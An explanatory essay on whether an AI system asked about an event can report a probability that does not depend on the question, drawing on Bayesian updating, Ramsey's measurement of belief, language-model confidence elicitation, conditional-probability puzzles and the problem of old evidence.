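# Whether AI Systems Can Report Probabilities That Do Not Depend on Being Asked

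## Degrees of belief and how an AI system is asked for them

People ask AI systems how likely it is that a patient has a disease, a bank will fail, or a bill will pass. Because people usually have some reason for asking, the question can carry information about the event. A system that takes this into account will report the probability of the event given that someone asked. *The Observer Effect for belief measurement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a woman asks a friend how likely it is that she has won the lottery, and he starts to wonder why she wants to know. People disagree about whether the system also holds a probability that does not depend on the question, and whether anyone can find out what it is.

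### Credence, evidence and background

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two rules that most philosophers who work with credences accept. First, credences should behave like probabilities, so none is negative, and they add up to 1 across a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. Second, a person who gets new evidence should lower their credence to 0 in every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiply their other credences by the same factor so that they add up to 1 again.

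Conditional probability is the result of that scaling. The probability of E given Q, written P(E|Q), is the share of Q's probability that falls where E is also true:

P(E|Q) = P(E and Q) / P(Q)

For a yes-or-no event it is easier to work with odds, meaning the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not (so 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4). Bayes' rule then takes this form:

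odds of E after learning Q = L × odds of E before, where L = P(Q|E) / P(Q|not E)

Let Q be the event that someone asked about E. The likelihood ratio of the question, L, is the probability of Q if E is true divided by the probability of Q if E is false.

Suppose an AI system monitors a city's 10,000 water mains. It has data showing that 200 of them are leaking, but not which ones, so its credence that any particular main leaks is 0.02, or odds of 1 to 49. The data also show that engineers ask about 30% of leaking mains, because they have seen a damp road, and about 3% of sound ones. When an engineer asks about a main, L is 30/3, or 10, so the odds become 10 to 49 and the credence rises to about 0.17. Counting gives the same answer, since engineers ask about 60 leaking mains and 294 sound ones, and 60 out of 354 is about 17%. The rise is correct even though the system's only new information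 about the main is that an engineer asked. If engineers picked mains at random, L would be 1 and the question would not change the credence.

The figure of 0.02 also depends on assumptions, since it rests on the count of leaks and on there being no reason to single out this main. Queen Mary University of London's *Conditional probability* treats P(A) as shorthand for P(A|K), where K is a body of knowledge, and allows the shorthand only while K stays constant. *Acknowledging Background Information with P(Q|I)* quotes a textbook by Sivia and Skilling as saying "there is no such thing as an absolute probability". So "unconditional credence" can only mean here the credence a system has, given everything it knows except that someone asked this question.

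Probability notation makes it easy to overlook the question being asked. University of Dundee's *Conditioning on information*, which uses examples from criminal trials, separates the information that a probability statement emphasises from the background that everyone leaves unstated. The fact that somebody asked is nearly always part of that background, where it looks like a constant even though it is one of the few things that change with every query.

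The unconditional credence also differs from the credence given that nobody asked. Engineers did not ask about 9,646 of the mains, and 140 of those leak, which is about 1.5%. The unconditional 2% is the average of the 17% and the 1.5%, weighted by how often each case comes up. In this example, the fact that nobody asked about a main is weak evidence that it does not leak.

### Ramsey's measurement of belief

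All this assumes that a credence can be given a number. The classic account of how comes from the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926). He first considered whether the degree of a belief might be the strength of a feeling, but rejected this because people feel almost nothing about what they take most for granted. He concluded that it is a disposition, namely how far someone is prepared to act on the belief in circumstances where it matters. Someone can have this disposition even if those circumstances never arise, just as arsenic is poisonous whether or not anyone eats it.

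His example is a traveller at a crossroads who rather thinks that one of two roads is right, and who can see a man across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is, the less far he will walk to check. If the right destination is worth r to him and the wrong one w, and if d is the greatest distance he would go, at a cost of f(d), then his credence that he is on the right road is

p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)

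If a traveller has 10 units of value at stake and would accept at most 2 units of walking, their credence is 0.8.

A belief of degree 2/3 goes with a willingness to bet at 2 to 1, and the old way of measuring a person's belief is to find the lowest odds they will accept. Ramsey thought this method basically sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich man than to a poor one and some people enjoy a gamble. He also worried that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter" the person's "state of opinion".

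He compared this to measuring an electric field. The field's intensity at a point is the force that would act on a unit charge placed there, and physicists routinely measure hypothetical quantities like this. But a real charge moves the surrounding charges, which changes the field being measured. Similarly, someone could have a definite belief before a bet that the bet fails to measure. Physicists avoid the problem by imagining an ever smaller test charge. The closest equivalent is a question whose likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it is not obvious that an asker can always arrange that.

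Ramsey's own procedure replaced money bets with choices between whole courses of the world. If a person finds a certain outcome worth 7 exactly as good as a gamble worth 10 if p is true and 0 if it is false, the person's credence in p is 0.7. To offer such choices, the experimenter would have to persuade the person that the experimenter had the powers of the Almighty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) gives the usual objection that anyone who came to believe this would revise many other beliefs too. The procedure could therefore substantially change the beliefs it was meant to measure. Ramsey recognized that offering a bet could change a person's beliefs, but he did not discuss this problem for his own procedure.

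Ramsey made another distinction that bears on questions. He warned that a person's degree of belief in p given q may differ from the degree of belief in p the person would have after learning q. The first fixes the odds the person would accept now on a bet on p that counts only if q is true. The encyclopedia's entry illustrates the difference with a pile of cards that holds two red kings and one black king. The credence that a card is red, given that it is a king, is 2/3, but someone who draws a king and looks at it sees its color and no longer has a credence of 2/3 that it is red.

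Questions also carry more information than the fact that somebody asked. The system monitoring the water mains receives a question from a particular engineer, in particular words, at three in the morning. The query context is everything present when the system answers: the question, its wording, the asker, the instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation. A correct L has to take all of it into account.

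### Getting a number out of a language model

Ramsey held that the degree of a belief has no precise meaning until someone specifies how to measure it. He compared it to the time between two events, which physicists had thought unambiguous until Einstein. His point also applies to language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. Researchers have several ways to get a degree of belief from such a network. Keeling and Street (2024) explain three of them in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, using the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* as an example.

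The simplest way is to ask the model how confident it is. The number it writes, say 75%, is called a stated probability. The second way is to give the model the claim followed by "True or False?" and read the probability that the network assigns to "True" as the next token. This requires access to the network's token probabilities, not only its text. The third way is to ask many times who directed the film and count the answers. If the model answers "David Fincher" 95 times in 100, the researcher infers a credence of about 0.95. If it gives that answer 40 times and splits the rest between Quentin Tarantino and Sofia Coppola, the inferred credence is about 0.4.

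Another approach examines a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, instead of its output. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations without changing the model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate from a forecasting model's activations whether its forecast would turn out correct. A probe's estimate may not be the model's real opinion, because the researchers train the probe with the right answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) repeats a standard caution that a probe may learn the task itself and reveal little about what the model represents.

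Researchers have also started using bets again. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 different prompts about every case. Some asked for a probability. Others asked the model to act if the probability exceeded 33%, to decide whether to act if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet at 2 to 1. The researchers matched these decision prompts so that a consistent decision-maker would treat them alike. This is close to what Ramsey had in mind, with the advantage that a researcher can give each prompt to a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the others.

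These methods may not all measure the same thing. A token probability is primarily a probability about text. If a network assigns 0.6 to "Fincher" and 0.3 to "David" as the first word of its answer, neither number is its confidence that David Fincher directed the film. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if these credences exist, the usual techniques might fail to track them.

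### Calibration and coherence

Researchers can't observe a credence directly, so they check the reported numbers in two ways. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Ramsey described a similar standard, writing that if someone always infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, their best degree of belief is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

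A set of probabilities is coherent if it satisfies the axioms of probability, regardless of what happens in the world. The usual argument for coherence is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. That person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false, and so spends $105 to get back $100.

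A forecaster can be calibrated without being coherent, and vice versa. Suppose that in one town, rain follows on 60 of 100 cloudy mornings and 40 of 100 clear ones. When people ask whether it will rain, the local forecaster looks at the sky and says 60% or 40%. When they ask whether it will stay dry, he always says 50% without looking. His answers to both questions are perfectly calibrated, since half of the 200 days are dry. But on a cloudy morning he gives rain 60% and no rain 50%, which add up to 110%, so anyone who sells him a $100 ticket on each outcome at those prices makes $10. Another forecaster says 90% for rain and 10% for dry every day. She is coherent but badly calibrated, because it rains on only half the days.

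Calibration also does not show that a number expresses a belief, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, a point Keeling and Street cite.

The method used to measure a model's confidence affects how well calibrated that confidence is. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared 23 variants of open models on the same multiple-choice questions, 1,000 in each of seven languages. They scored each method by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Token probabilities did best, followed by agreement among ten repeated samples, then verbal hedges such as "probably" (converted to numbers using native speakers' ratings). Stated percentages did worst, and the models tended to give multiples of five.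 Some verbalised answers gave the model's chosen option a confidence below 25%, which is inconsistent because the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

The order changed, however, when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and had some of the models write freely. Hedges then had a lower error than token probabilities (0.490 versus 0.537), but both errors are very large. The models in the study had at most 32 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for the largest systems.

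### Three ways a question can move an answer

In the water main example, the system would have held a probability of 2% if the engineer had not asked, but it answers 17% when asked. The engineer's question is itself evidence, so the difference is not an error.

If the same engineer, with the same reasons for asking, instead asks whether the main is sound and the system answers 70%, that implies a 30% chance of a leak. Nothing about the pipe or the engineer explains the jump from 17%, so the wording is a source of bias or noise. Language models are prone to this. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers, and therefore their accuracy, fixed and changed only the text that preceded them. The average token score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

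Finally, the answer may help cause the event. For example, a report of 17% may lead someone to send out a crew, whose digger cracks an old pipe that had been holding. The right number then depends on which number the system gives, because people act differently on different numbers. Counterfactual oracles address this problem. An oracle is an AI system used only to answer questions, and the designers of a counterfactual oracle score it only in the rare cases where they erase its answer before anyone reads it. Erasing the answer does not remove the evidence that comes from somebody having asked the question.

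Ramsey's bet can have all three effects. A bookmaker who offers generous odds on a horse may know it is lame. The excitement of betting may distort the bettor's judgement. And a runner who accepts a bet on her finishing time will probably train harder.

In principle, an experimenter can separate these effects. They can isolate the evidence by keeping the words the same and changing how the asker chose the question, for instance by drawing mains at random and telling the system so. They can isolate the wording by paraphrasing the question while keeping the asker's reasons the same, and remove the answer's influence by hiding it from everyone who could act on it. Wording is harder to isolate when it is itself evidence. An engineer who writes "has that main gone again?" evidently knows something about its history. A shift between two phrasings therefore counts as bias only to the extent that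 the choice of phrase is unrelated to the pipe's condition, and finding that out takes data on what engineers write and which mains turn out to leak.

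## The view that every answer is conditional on the question

*The Observer Effect for belief measurement* gives an example in which Alice has a lottery ticket and asks her friend Bob how likely it is that she won. Bob first thinks of answering one divided by the number of tickets, but then he suspects that she may be asking because she won, and he settles on a higher number. The post generalizes this to any oracle, which will report P(E | E is queried) rather than P(E) when someone asks it about an event E.

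Each step in this argument is hard to reject. Anyone who wants accurate beliefs should use all their evidence. A question is evidence about E whenever L, its likelihood ratio, is not 1. An oracle must receive a question before answering it, so it has this evidence when it answers. If it gave the probability it held before the question, it would be reporting a credence it no longer holds. A smarter oracle would not avoid the problem, because it would be better at guessing why people ask.

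### How far a question can move an answer

Let p be the oracle's unconditional credence in E. The odds start at p to 1 − p, and the question makes them Lp to 1 − p. Turning the odds back into a probability gives

answer = Lp / (Lp + 1 − p)

and subtracting p gives the size of the shift:

answer − p = (L − 1) × p × (1 − p) / (Lp + 1 − p)

The shift is zero only if L is 1 or p is 0 or 1.

L will rarely be exactly 1, but a small departure from 1 changes the answer little. For L above 1, the largest shift is (√L − 1)/(√L + 1), which occurs when p is 1/(1 + √L). If L is 1.1, no answer can move by more than about 2.4 percentage points. If L is 2, the limit is about 17 points. If L is 10, it is about 52 points, enough to take a credence from 24% to 76%.

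### Why the answers add up to more than 1

Percentage points are a poor guide to changes in the probability of rare events, such as winning a lottery. Suppose a million people hold one ticket each and exactly one ticket wins. The winner has a 0.5 probability of asking Bob about her chances, and each loser has a 0.001 probability. L is then 500, and Bob should tell Alice that her chance of winning is about 1 in 2,000. Counting gives the same result, since an average of 0.5 winners and about 1,000 losers ask per lottery. Alice's question raises Bob's credence by only a twentieth of a percentage point, but makes it 500 times as high.

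If all million holders ask, and Bob answers each with no memory of the others, he gives a million answers of about 1 in 2,000. These add up to about 500, although only one ticket can win, so the probabilities should add up to at most 1. Someone who asked about every ticket in turn to learn Bob's probability distribution would get numbers that don't form one.

Bob's answers would still add up to more than 1 if he remembered the last 10,000 askers, although he would give the next one a lower probability. A lottery with three tickets shows this. Suppose L is 3, each holder's decision to ask depends only on their own ticket, and the order in which they ask carries no information. Every ticket starts with a weight of 1. Each question triples the weight of the asker's ticket, and Bob's credence that a ticket has won is its share of the total weight.

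| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After holder 1 asks | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| After holder 2 asks | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| After holder 3 asks | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Bob tells the first holder 0.6, the second 3/7 and the third 1/3, which add up to 1.36. If someone erased his memory before each question, he would tell all three 0.6, for a total of 1.8.

In the million-ticket lottery, memory reduces the total from 500 to about 6.2. (With many tickets, the total is close to L × ln L / (L − 1).) The last holder hears exactly one in a million, because by then everyone has asked and the evidence from their questions cancels out, but earlier holders have already heard higher numbers. The post adds that Bob would come to suspect that every holder will ask, which in effect lowers L as he goes along. The later answers then fall faster, while the first stays the same.

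Bob has not broken any axiom of probability. The axioms require his credences in the three tickets to add up to 1 given the same evidence, and they do in every row of the table. His answers lie on the diagonal, one from each row, so they rest on different evidence and don't have to add up to 1.

A bookmaker who sells Bob bets at the prices he states makes no profit on average, even though those prices can add up to more than the payout. Suppose that whenever a holder asks, Bob buys a bet that pays $1 if that holder has won, at the price he has just stated. The holders take turns, winners ask with probability 0.9 and losers with probability 0.3, and Bob also takes account of anyone who stays silent. When the first holder asks, Bob does not know whether the others will. All three ask in 8.1% of lotteries, and Bob then pays $1.36 and gets back $1, losing 36 cents. In the other 91.9% he gains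 about 3 cents on average, which offsets those losses over many lotteries.

The bookmaker would have to make sure that all three holders ask in order to guarantee the loss. Winners would then be no more likely to ask than losers, so L would be 1, and Bob would say 1/3 every time if he knew about the arrangement. He faces a guaranteed loss only if someone arranges the questions without his knowledge.

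### Older puzzles about how information arrives

The post relates its problem to the familiar advice that a Bayesian should update on having observed the evidence as well as on the evidence itself. With an oracle, the asker wants the reverse. The advice comes from a long argument over puzzles. In *Comment* (2021), the probability theorist Glenn Shafer dates paradoxes of conditional probability to the late 19th century and notes that no consensus has emerged on how to explain them.

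The most famous example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers a switch to door 2. The contestant has now learned both that door 3 hides a goat and that the host chose to open it. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3, and if he chooses at random, he opens door 3 half the time. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car, and switching wins two times out of three. Many people think the two closed doors are equally likely because they consider only that the car is not behind door 3, and ignore how the host chose which door to open.

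The formula for L gives the same result. The host opens door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1. He also opens it half the time if the car is elsewhere, because he always opens it if the car is behind door 2 and never does if the car is behind door 3. So L is 1 for door 1, and the probability that the car is there stays at 1/3.

Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that the right answer to the Monty Hall problem depends on how the host chooses which door to open. If he always opens the same door regardless of what is behind it, and it turns out to be empty, the other two doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the contestant should not switch.

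Yudkowsky also describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both initially equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report the results of exactly those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads. If the speaker's rule was to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favors tails. The listener hears the same true sentence in both cases. A question is also something a person chose to say, so what a listener can infer from it depends on how the person chose it, even though a question asserts nothing.

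The two-child problem makes a similar point. A woman has two children and at least one is a boy. How likely is it that both are? *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners* (Neufeld and Finnestad, 2021) gives two answers, depending on how the information was obtained. There are four equally likely kinds of family by sex and birth order. If someone learns only that the family is not girl-girl, three kinds are left and the answer is 1/3. But if they pick a family at random, then meet one of its children at random, and the child is a boy, the answer is 1/2, because the child they meet is always a boy in a two-boy family but only half the time in a mixed one.

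Small details can matter too. If we know only that at least one of two children is a boy born on a Tuesday, crossing out the families that do not fit gives a probability of 13/27 that both are boys. If we meet one of the children at random and he turns out to be a Tuesday-born boy, the probability is still exactly 1/2. *Variations on the two-child problem* (2023) discusses a version in which one child is a boy named Adam, where the usual answer is about 1/2, and points out that these usual answers rest on a tacit assumption about how the information was obtained. In a blog post, *Hype about conditional probability puzzles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman complained about the Tuesday version, in which a man called Foshee announces that he has a boy born on a Tuesday. Gelman thinks that solving it requires a model of what else Foshee might have said.

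Bar-Hillel and Falk concluded in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982) that a probability model for such a problem should represent both the outcome someone learned and the procedure that produced it. In 1986 Nathan objected that the puzzles are too ambiguous for mathematics to solve. Bar-Hillel replied in *Discussion: How To Solve Probability Teasers* that real-life problems seldom come with a guarantee that they are unambiguous. This is certainly true of questions to an AI system, where Bob has to answer even though Alice does not explain how she came to ask.

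### What it takes to get L right

Bob can make the correction only if he knows something about how winners and losers behave. The three prisoners puzzle shows what happens when a reasoner lacks that knowledge. *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (Shafer, 1992) analyzes a version in which the authorities will execute one of three prisoners and release the others. Art, one of the three, gives each of them a 1/3 chance of being executed. He persuades a guard, who may not reveal Art's own fate, to name one prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl.

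If Art just crosses Carl off, his own chance of execution rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would rise just as much if the guard named the third prisoner, so Art would have made his prospects worse by asking. To do better, he needs to know how the guard chooses when Art is the victim and either name would be true. Let q be the chance that the guard names Carl in that case. If Art is not the victim, the guard names Carl half the time, so L is 2q and Art's chance of execution is q/(1 + q). This is still 1/3 if the guard picks at random, but it could be anything from 0 to 1/2. If Art has no idea how the guard chooses, Shafer concludes, he "has no way of making a good Bayesian argument".

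An oracle can easily be in Art's position. The unconditional credence for the water main is 2%. If the system knows only that L is between 0.5 and 10, the correct answer could be anything from 1% to 17%.

Shafer argues that updating requires a protocol, a set of rules that fixes what a person might learn at each step. He holds that someone who learns B may update on it in the standard way only if a protocol singled out B beforehand as one of the things they might learn. This condition can exclude most events. Three yes-or-no observations have 8 possible sequences of results, and so 256 events (sets of sequences) to which one could assign a probability. But if a person receives the observations in a fixed order, only 15 of those events can ever describe what they have learned, counting the start, when they have learned nothing. Shafer therefore calls the idea of a method for updating on any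 event whatever "illusory".

The usual Bayesian reply is to condition on everything one learns, including the fact that one learned it. The argument about Alice and Bob does the same. Shafer answers that this tacitly assumes a protocol, and that people who make the assumption explicit can see that they often cannot meet it. They would need a probability model of their entire learning process. A public AI system would need a probability for each possible question, in each possible wording, in every state of the world. This is a strong objection to the claim that such a system always has one correct number to report. It is a much weaker defense of the original p, because not knowing L is no reason to think that L is 1.

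He is less strict in his 1992 paper, where he says that an argument without a full protocol can still persuade if the choice of information was not systematically biased. He also describes a case in which the protocol exists. If people use a large expert system repeatedly under fairly constant conditions, with rules for when they ask which questions, its database can supply the frequencies. The water utility in the example is close to this case because it can count how often engineers ask about leaking and sound mains. A general chatbot that answers a one-off question about a merger has nothing comparable to count.

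Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, work out exactly when a reasoner can ignore the protocol. They distinguish a "naive space", which lists only the ways the world might be, from a "sophisticated space", which also lists what the reasoner might observe in each case. Suppose the reasoner observes that the truth is in a set U. Conditioning on U in the naive space gives the right answer only if that observation was equally likely in every world in U with positive probability. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random.

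A bare question rules nothing out, so U contains every possible world, and conditioning on U in the naive space leaves p unchanged. By the same condition, this is right for every event only if the question was equally likely in every possible world, which makes L equal to 1 for every event. The formula for the shift gave the same result for a single event.

Grünwald and Halpern also prove that the condition holds automatically only when the possible observations never overlap, so that each world allows just one of them. Questions overlap almost completely, because people can ask nearly any question no matter what is true. L may still be 1, but that depends on the asker's reasons and cannot be determined from the form of the question. Grünwald and Halpern cite a result by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that observations alone can never refute coarsening at random. To find out whether L is 1,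 the utility therefore needs more than a list of past questions; it also has to check which mains leaked.

Even with a known protocol, the calculation may be too large. Grünwald and Halpern describe a computer system that tracks which of 100 people have a disease. There are 2^100 possible worlds, even before counting the information the system might receive in each. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes other update rules for cases where naive conditioning gives wrong answers and conditioning in the full space is impractical.

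### Routine questions and questions that lower the answer

The fact that a question was asked matters less when the reason for asking is unrelated to the event. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes this point about prediction markets, where people bet on future events and others read the prices as probabilities. The commenter says that if an organization uses such a market to make decisions, bettors should take into account that somebody thought the question worth asking, but that this matters much less if law or standard practice requires the question.

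L can fall sharply if even a few people ask out of habit. In the million-ticket lottery, L was 500 only because losers hardly ever asked. Suppose 1% of holders ask Bob out of habit, whatever their ticket, and the rest behave as before. Winners now ask with probability 0.505 and losers with probability 0.011, so L falls to about 46. If 90% ask out of habit, L is about 1.06 and Bob's answer is almost exactly one in a million. L can be very high only if people very rarely ask the question when the event is false, and such questions are probably unusual in practice. For example, hospitals ask about the same risks for every patient they admit, and banks run the same credit check on every applicant.

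Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure of this kind that always satisfies their condition. The procedure selects a sensor independently of the state of the world, and the sensor then reports which of several non-overlapping possibilities is true. A timetable that tells engineers which water main to ask about next can serve as the selection step, but only if it is independent of the leaks. If the utility schedules its oldest pipes most often and the system does not know each pipe's age, even a scheduled question is evidence of a leak.

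L can also be below 1, so that the question lowers the answer. This may be true of Alice's question. The post assumes that winners are more likely to ask, but lottery winners have usually checked the numbers and don't need to ask a friend for the odds. If winners ask with probability 0.0005 and losers with probability 0.001, L is 0.5 and Bob should say one in two million. The answers then add up to less than 1. With three tickets and an L of 1/3, Bob would say 1/7, 1/5 and 1/3 if he remembered the earlier questions, for a total of 0.68. Without memory he would say 1/7 three times, for a total of 0.43. Nobody can tell whether a question will raise or lower an answer without knowing why people ask it.

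A further difficulty for the view is that its derivation assumes p, the unconditional credence. Bob has to start from one in a million to arrive at 1 in 2,000, so he knows his unconditional credence and could tell Alice both numbers. The argument shows that his current credence depends on her question, but it leaves open whether he can also report his earlier one. The post suggests that this might be harder for an oracle that has no explicit probability distribution and calculates a probability only when someone asks for it. The question would then be part of the calculation from the first step, and the oracle would never have computed p.

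## The view that the unconditional belief can be recovered by asking differently

Since Bob knows his unconditional credence, Alice may be able to get it by wording her question differently. A commenter on *The Observer Effect for belief measurement* suggests that she ask what probability he would have given before she asked. If that works, an oracle that reports P(E|Q) has made no mistake, because Alice wanted P(E) and should have asked for it.

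An engineer may have good reason to want the unconditional probability. Suppose she asks whether a water main is leaking because the road above it is damp, and a damp road is ten times as likely over a leaking main as over a sound one. The system's unconditional probability of a leak is 2%, but it has inferred that engineers ask for reasons like this, so it answers 17%. If she then allows for the damp road herself, she multiplies the odds by ten again and arrives at 67%, counting the same evidence twice. If she had started from 2%, she would have arrived at 17%.

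### Asking for the earlier number

The post's author thinks the commenter's suggestion fails for the same reason as a disclaimer. Alice could add that she is only probing and that Bob should not update on her question. The author expects this to shrink the update a bit, but Bob still has reason to update if Alice might say the same thing after winning. Suppose lottery winners attach the disclaimer to half of their questions and losers to 80% of theirs. L then falls from 500 to (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.001 × 0.8), or about 312, and Bob should say 1 in 3,200. If winners and losers use the disclaimer equally often, L stays at 500.

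But this calculation gives what Bob should believe about the ticket now, while the commenter asks what he believed before the question. Suppose, as an extreme case, that only winners ever ask "what was your probability before I asked?" Bob becomes certain that Alice has won when he hears the question, but his truthful answer is still one in a million, because the answer by definition excludes any evidence the question provides. The objection works only against an oracle that keeps answering the original question.

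The wording needs some care. An engineer might write that the pressure in a main fell overnight and ask, "How likely was a leak before I asked?" She presumably wants the system to use the pressure reading, but "before I asked" excludes the reading as well as the question, because both arrived in the same message. It is safer to spell out the condition by asking how likely a leak is, given the records and this reading, if someone had picked the main at random.

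Training can also work against an honest answer to the new question. If trainers penalize squared error on the mains that engineers ask about, the average penalty is 0.141 for an answer of 17% and 0.163 for an answer of 2%, however the engineers phrase their questions. The system will therefore learn to answer 17%. To reward an answer of 2%, the trainers have to score answers to the new question on mains drawn from the whole network.

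### The problem of old evidence

Bob can report the earlier number only if he can still work it out. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, showed how hard that can be. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Other physicists found the argument very strong, yet they were already practically certain of the anomaly, e. If P(e) is 1, then P(T|e), the probability of the theory given the anomaly, equals P(T), so by this reckoning the anomaly gave the theory no support.

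The natural repair is to use the credence the physicists would have had in the anomaly if they had not known about it. Alice asks Bob for the same kind of credence when she asks him to leave out her question. Glymour accepts the repair for coin flips, where someone who has just seen two heads and a tail can go back to the probability this result had before the flips. But belief in Mercury's anomaly grew over decades, so there is no single earlier credence to go back to. Leverrier computed the anomaly in the middle of the 19th century, Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890, and Doolittle obtained nearly the same value as Newcomb by a different method in 1912.

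Alice's question is like the coin flips because it reached Bob at a definite moment, when he already had a number. A long conversation can be more like the case of Mercury. An engineer may ask twenty questions about one street while the system fetches records, rules out causes and settles on a diagnosis. By the end, her suspicions have influenced which records the system looked at, and it is unclear what credence the system would have without them.

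Glymour also found that changing only the credence in e often produces credences that break the axioms of probability. He describes a procedure that avoids this with a rule of Richard Jeffrey's, which changes the credence in one proposition and keeps all credences conditional on it fixed. For the water main, the rule averages the 17% and the 1.5%, weighted by how often engineers ask, and gets back the unconditional 2%. The system must have kept the rate of asking and the 1.5% chance of a leak when nobody asks, or the counts behind them, because it cannot derive either number from its present credences. Once it is certain that someone asked, the formula for P(leak|not Q) is zero divided by zero. Asking a language model a question does not change its weights, so whatever would have produced the earlier answer is still there, but getting that answer takes another question.

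Questions can also change a credence by making someone think. Glymour considers the reply that physicists in 1915 learned the logical fact that the new theory entails the old anomaly. He thinks this is nearly right but doubts that entailment is the connection that matters. Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* rejects such theories, which go back to Daniel Garber, and argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough. A proposal by Sprenger combines logical learning with removing the old evidence. Pregel (2023) objects that the physicists' credence rose while they knew about the anomaly, so a story in which they don't know about it cannot explain the rise.

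Alice does not need to explain any rise, so Pregel's objection does not affect her. Logical learning does affect her, because Bob may never have thought about her ticket until she asked, and only then divided one by the number of tickets. If so, strictly speaking, he had no credence before her question. She wants the number he reaches by doing the division, without taking into account the fact that she asked.

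*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a system that would keep the earlier number by design. Each query supplies a statement y and a context x, and the predictor is trained to output the probability of y given x and a fixed body of data. The query selects one conditional probability from a distribution that is already settled. It does not itself count as evidence, and the predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next. Leaving the engineer out of x would give the 2%, and adding to x that an engineer asked about this main would give the 17%.

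This is the cleanest answer to the problem of old evidence, but so far it is a set of requirements, not a working system. Bengio and colleagues say that in practice the predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. A trained network might also respond to the choice of x. If people mostly mention a pipe's age when they suspect the pipe, the mention could raise the reported probability by more than the age justifies.

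### Erasing, averaging and dividing

If an oracle can't or won't give the earlier number, Alice has to work it out from the answers she gets. Erasing Bob's memory before each question, which for a language model only means starting a new conversation, stops earlier questions from affecting later answers. But Bob still hears the current question, which is why all three holders heard 0.6 in the three-ticket lottery.

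According to the post, erasure helps in symmetrical cases, where the answers at least keep the right proportions. The proportions are wrong when L varies. For example, if three tickets are equally likely to win, but the first holder asks whatever happens and the other two are each three times as likely to ask if they have won, Bob answers 1/3, 0.6 and 0.6.

Asking in every possible order and averaging the answers fails even with three tickets. Each ticket comes first, second and third equally often, so its average is the mean of 0.6, 3/7 and 1/3, or about 0.45. The three averages still add up to 1.36, because the answers add up to 1.36 in every order. The author also considers this method, but thinks it would take too much computation, since ten tickets already have 3,628,800 orders. Keeping only the last answer from each order, which is 1/3, would be better and needs just one order per ticket,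 but it works only if L is the same for every holder.

If Alice knows L, she can undo the update by dividing:

odds before the question = odds after the question / L

For the water main, dividing odds of 10 to 49 by 10 gives 1 to 49, or 2%. The L in this formula must be the value the oracle used, even if that value is wrong. If Bob believes that L is 500 when it is really 50, Alice must divide by 500 to recover his unconditional credence. Counting how often winners and losers ask would give her the true L, but that does not help if Bob has never seen the counts. She could ask him which L he used, but an oracle that can state its L can usually state its earlier probability too.

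Rounding also causes errors. If Bob rounds 0.05% up to 0.1%, dividing by 500 gives one in 500,000, which is twice the right figure.

### Decoys and schedules

The commenter who suggested "before I asked" also proposes that Alice generate a thousand questions at random and mix in the one she cares about. If Bob knows that any given question has a 99.9% chance of being random, the commenter says, being asked it tells him almost nothing. The post's author sees no obvious way for this to fail, except perhaps with an oracle smart enough to guess which question is the real one.

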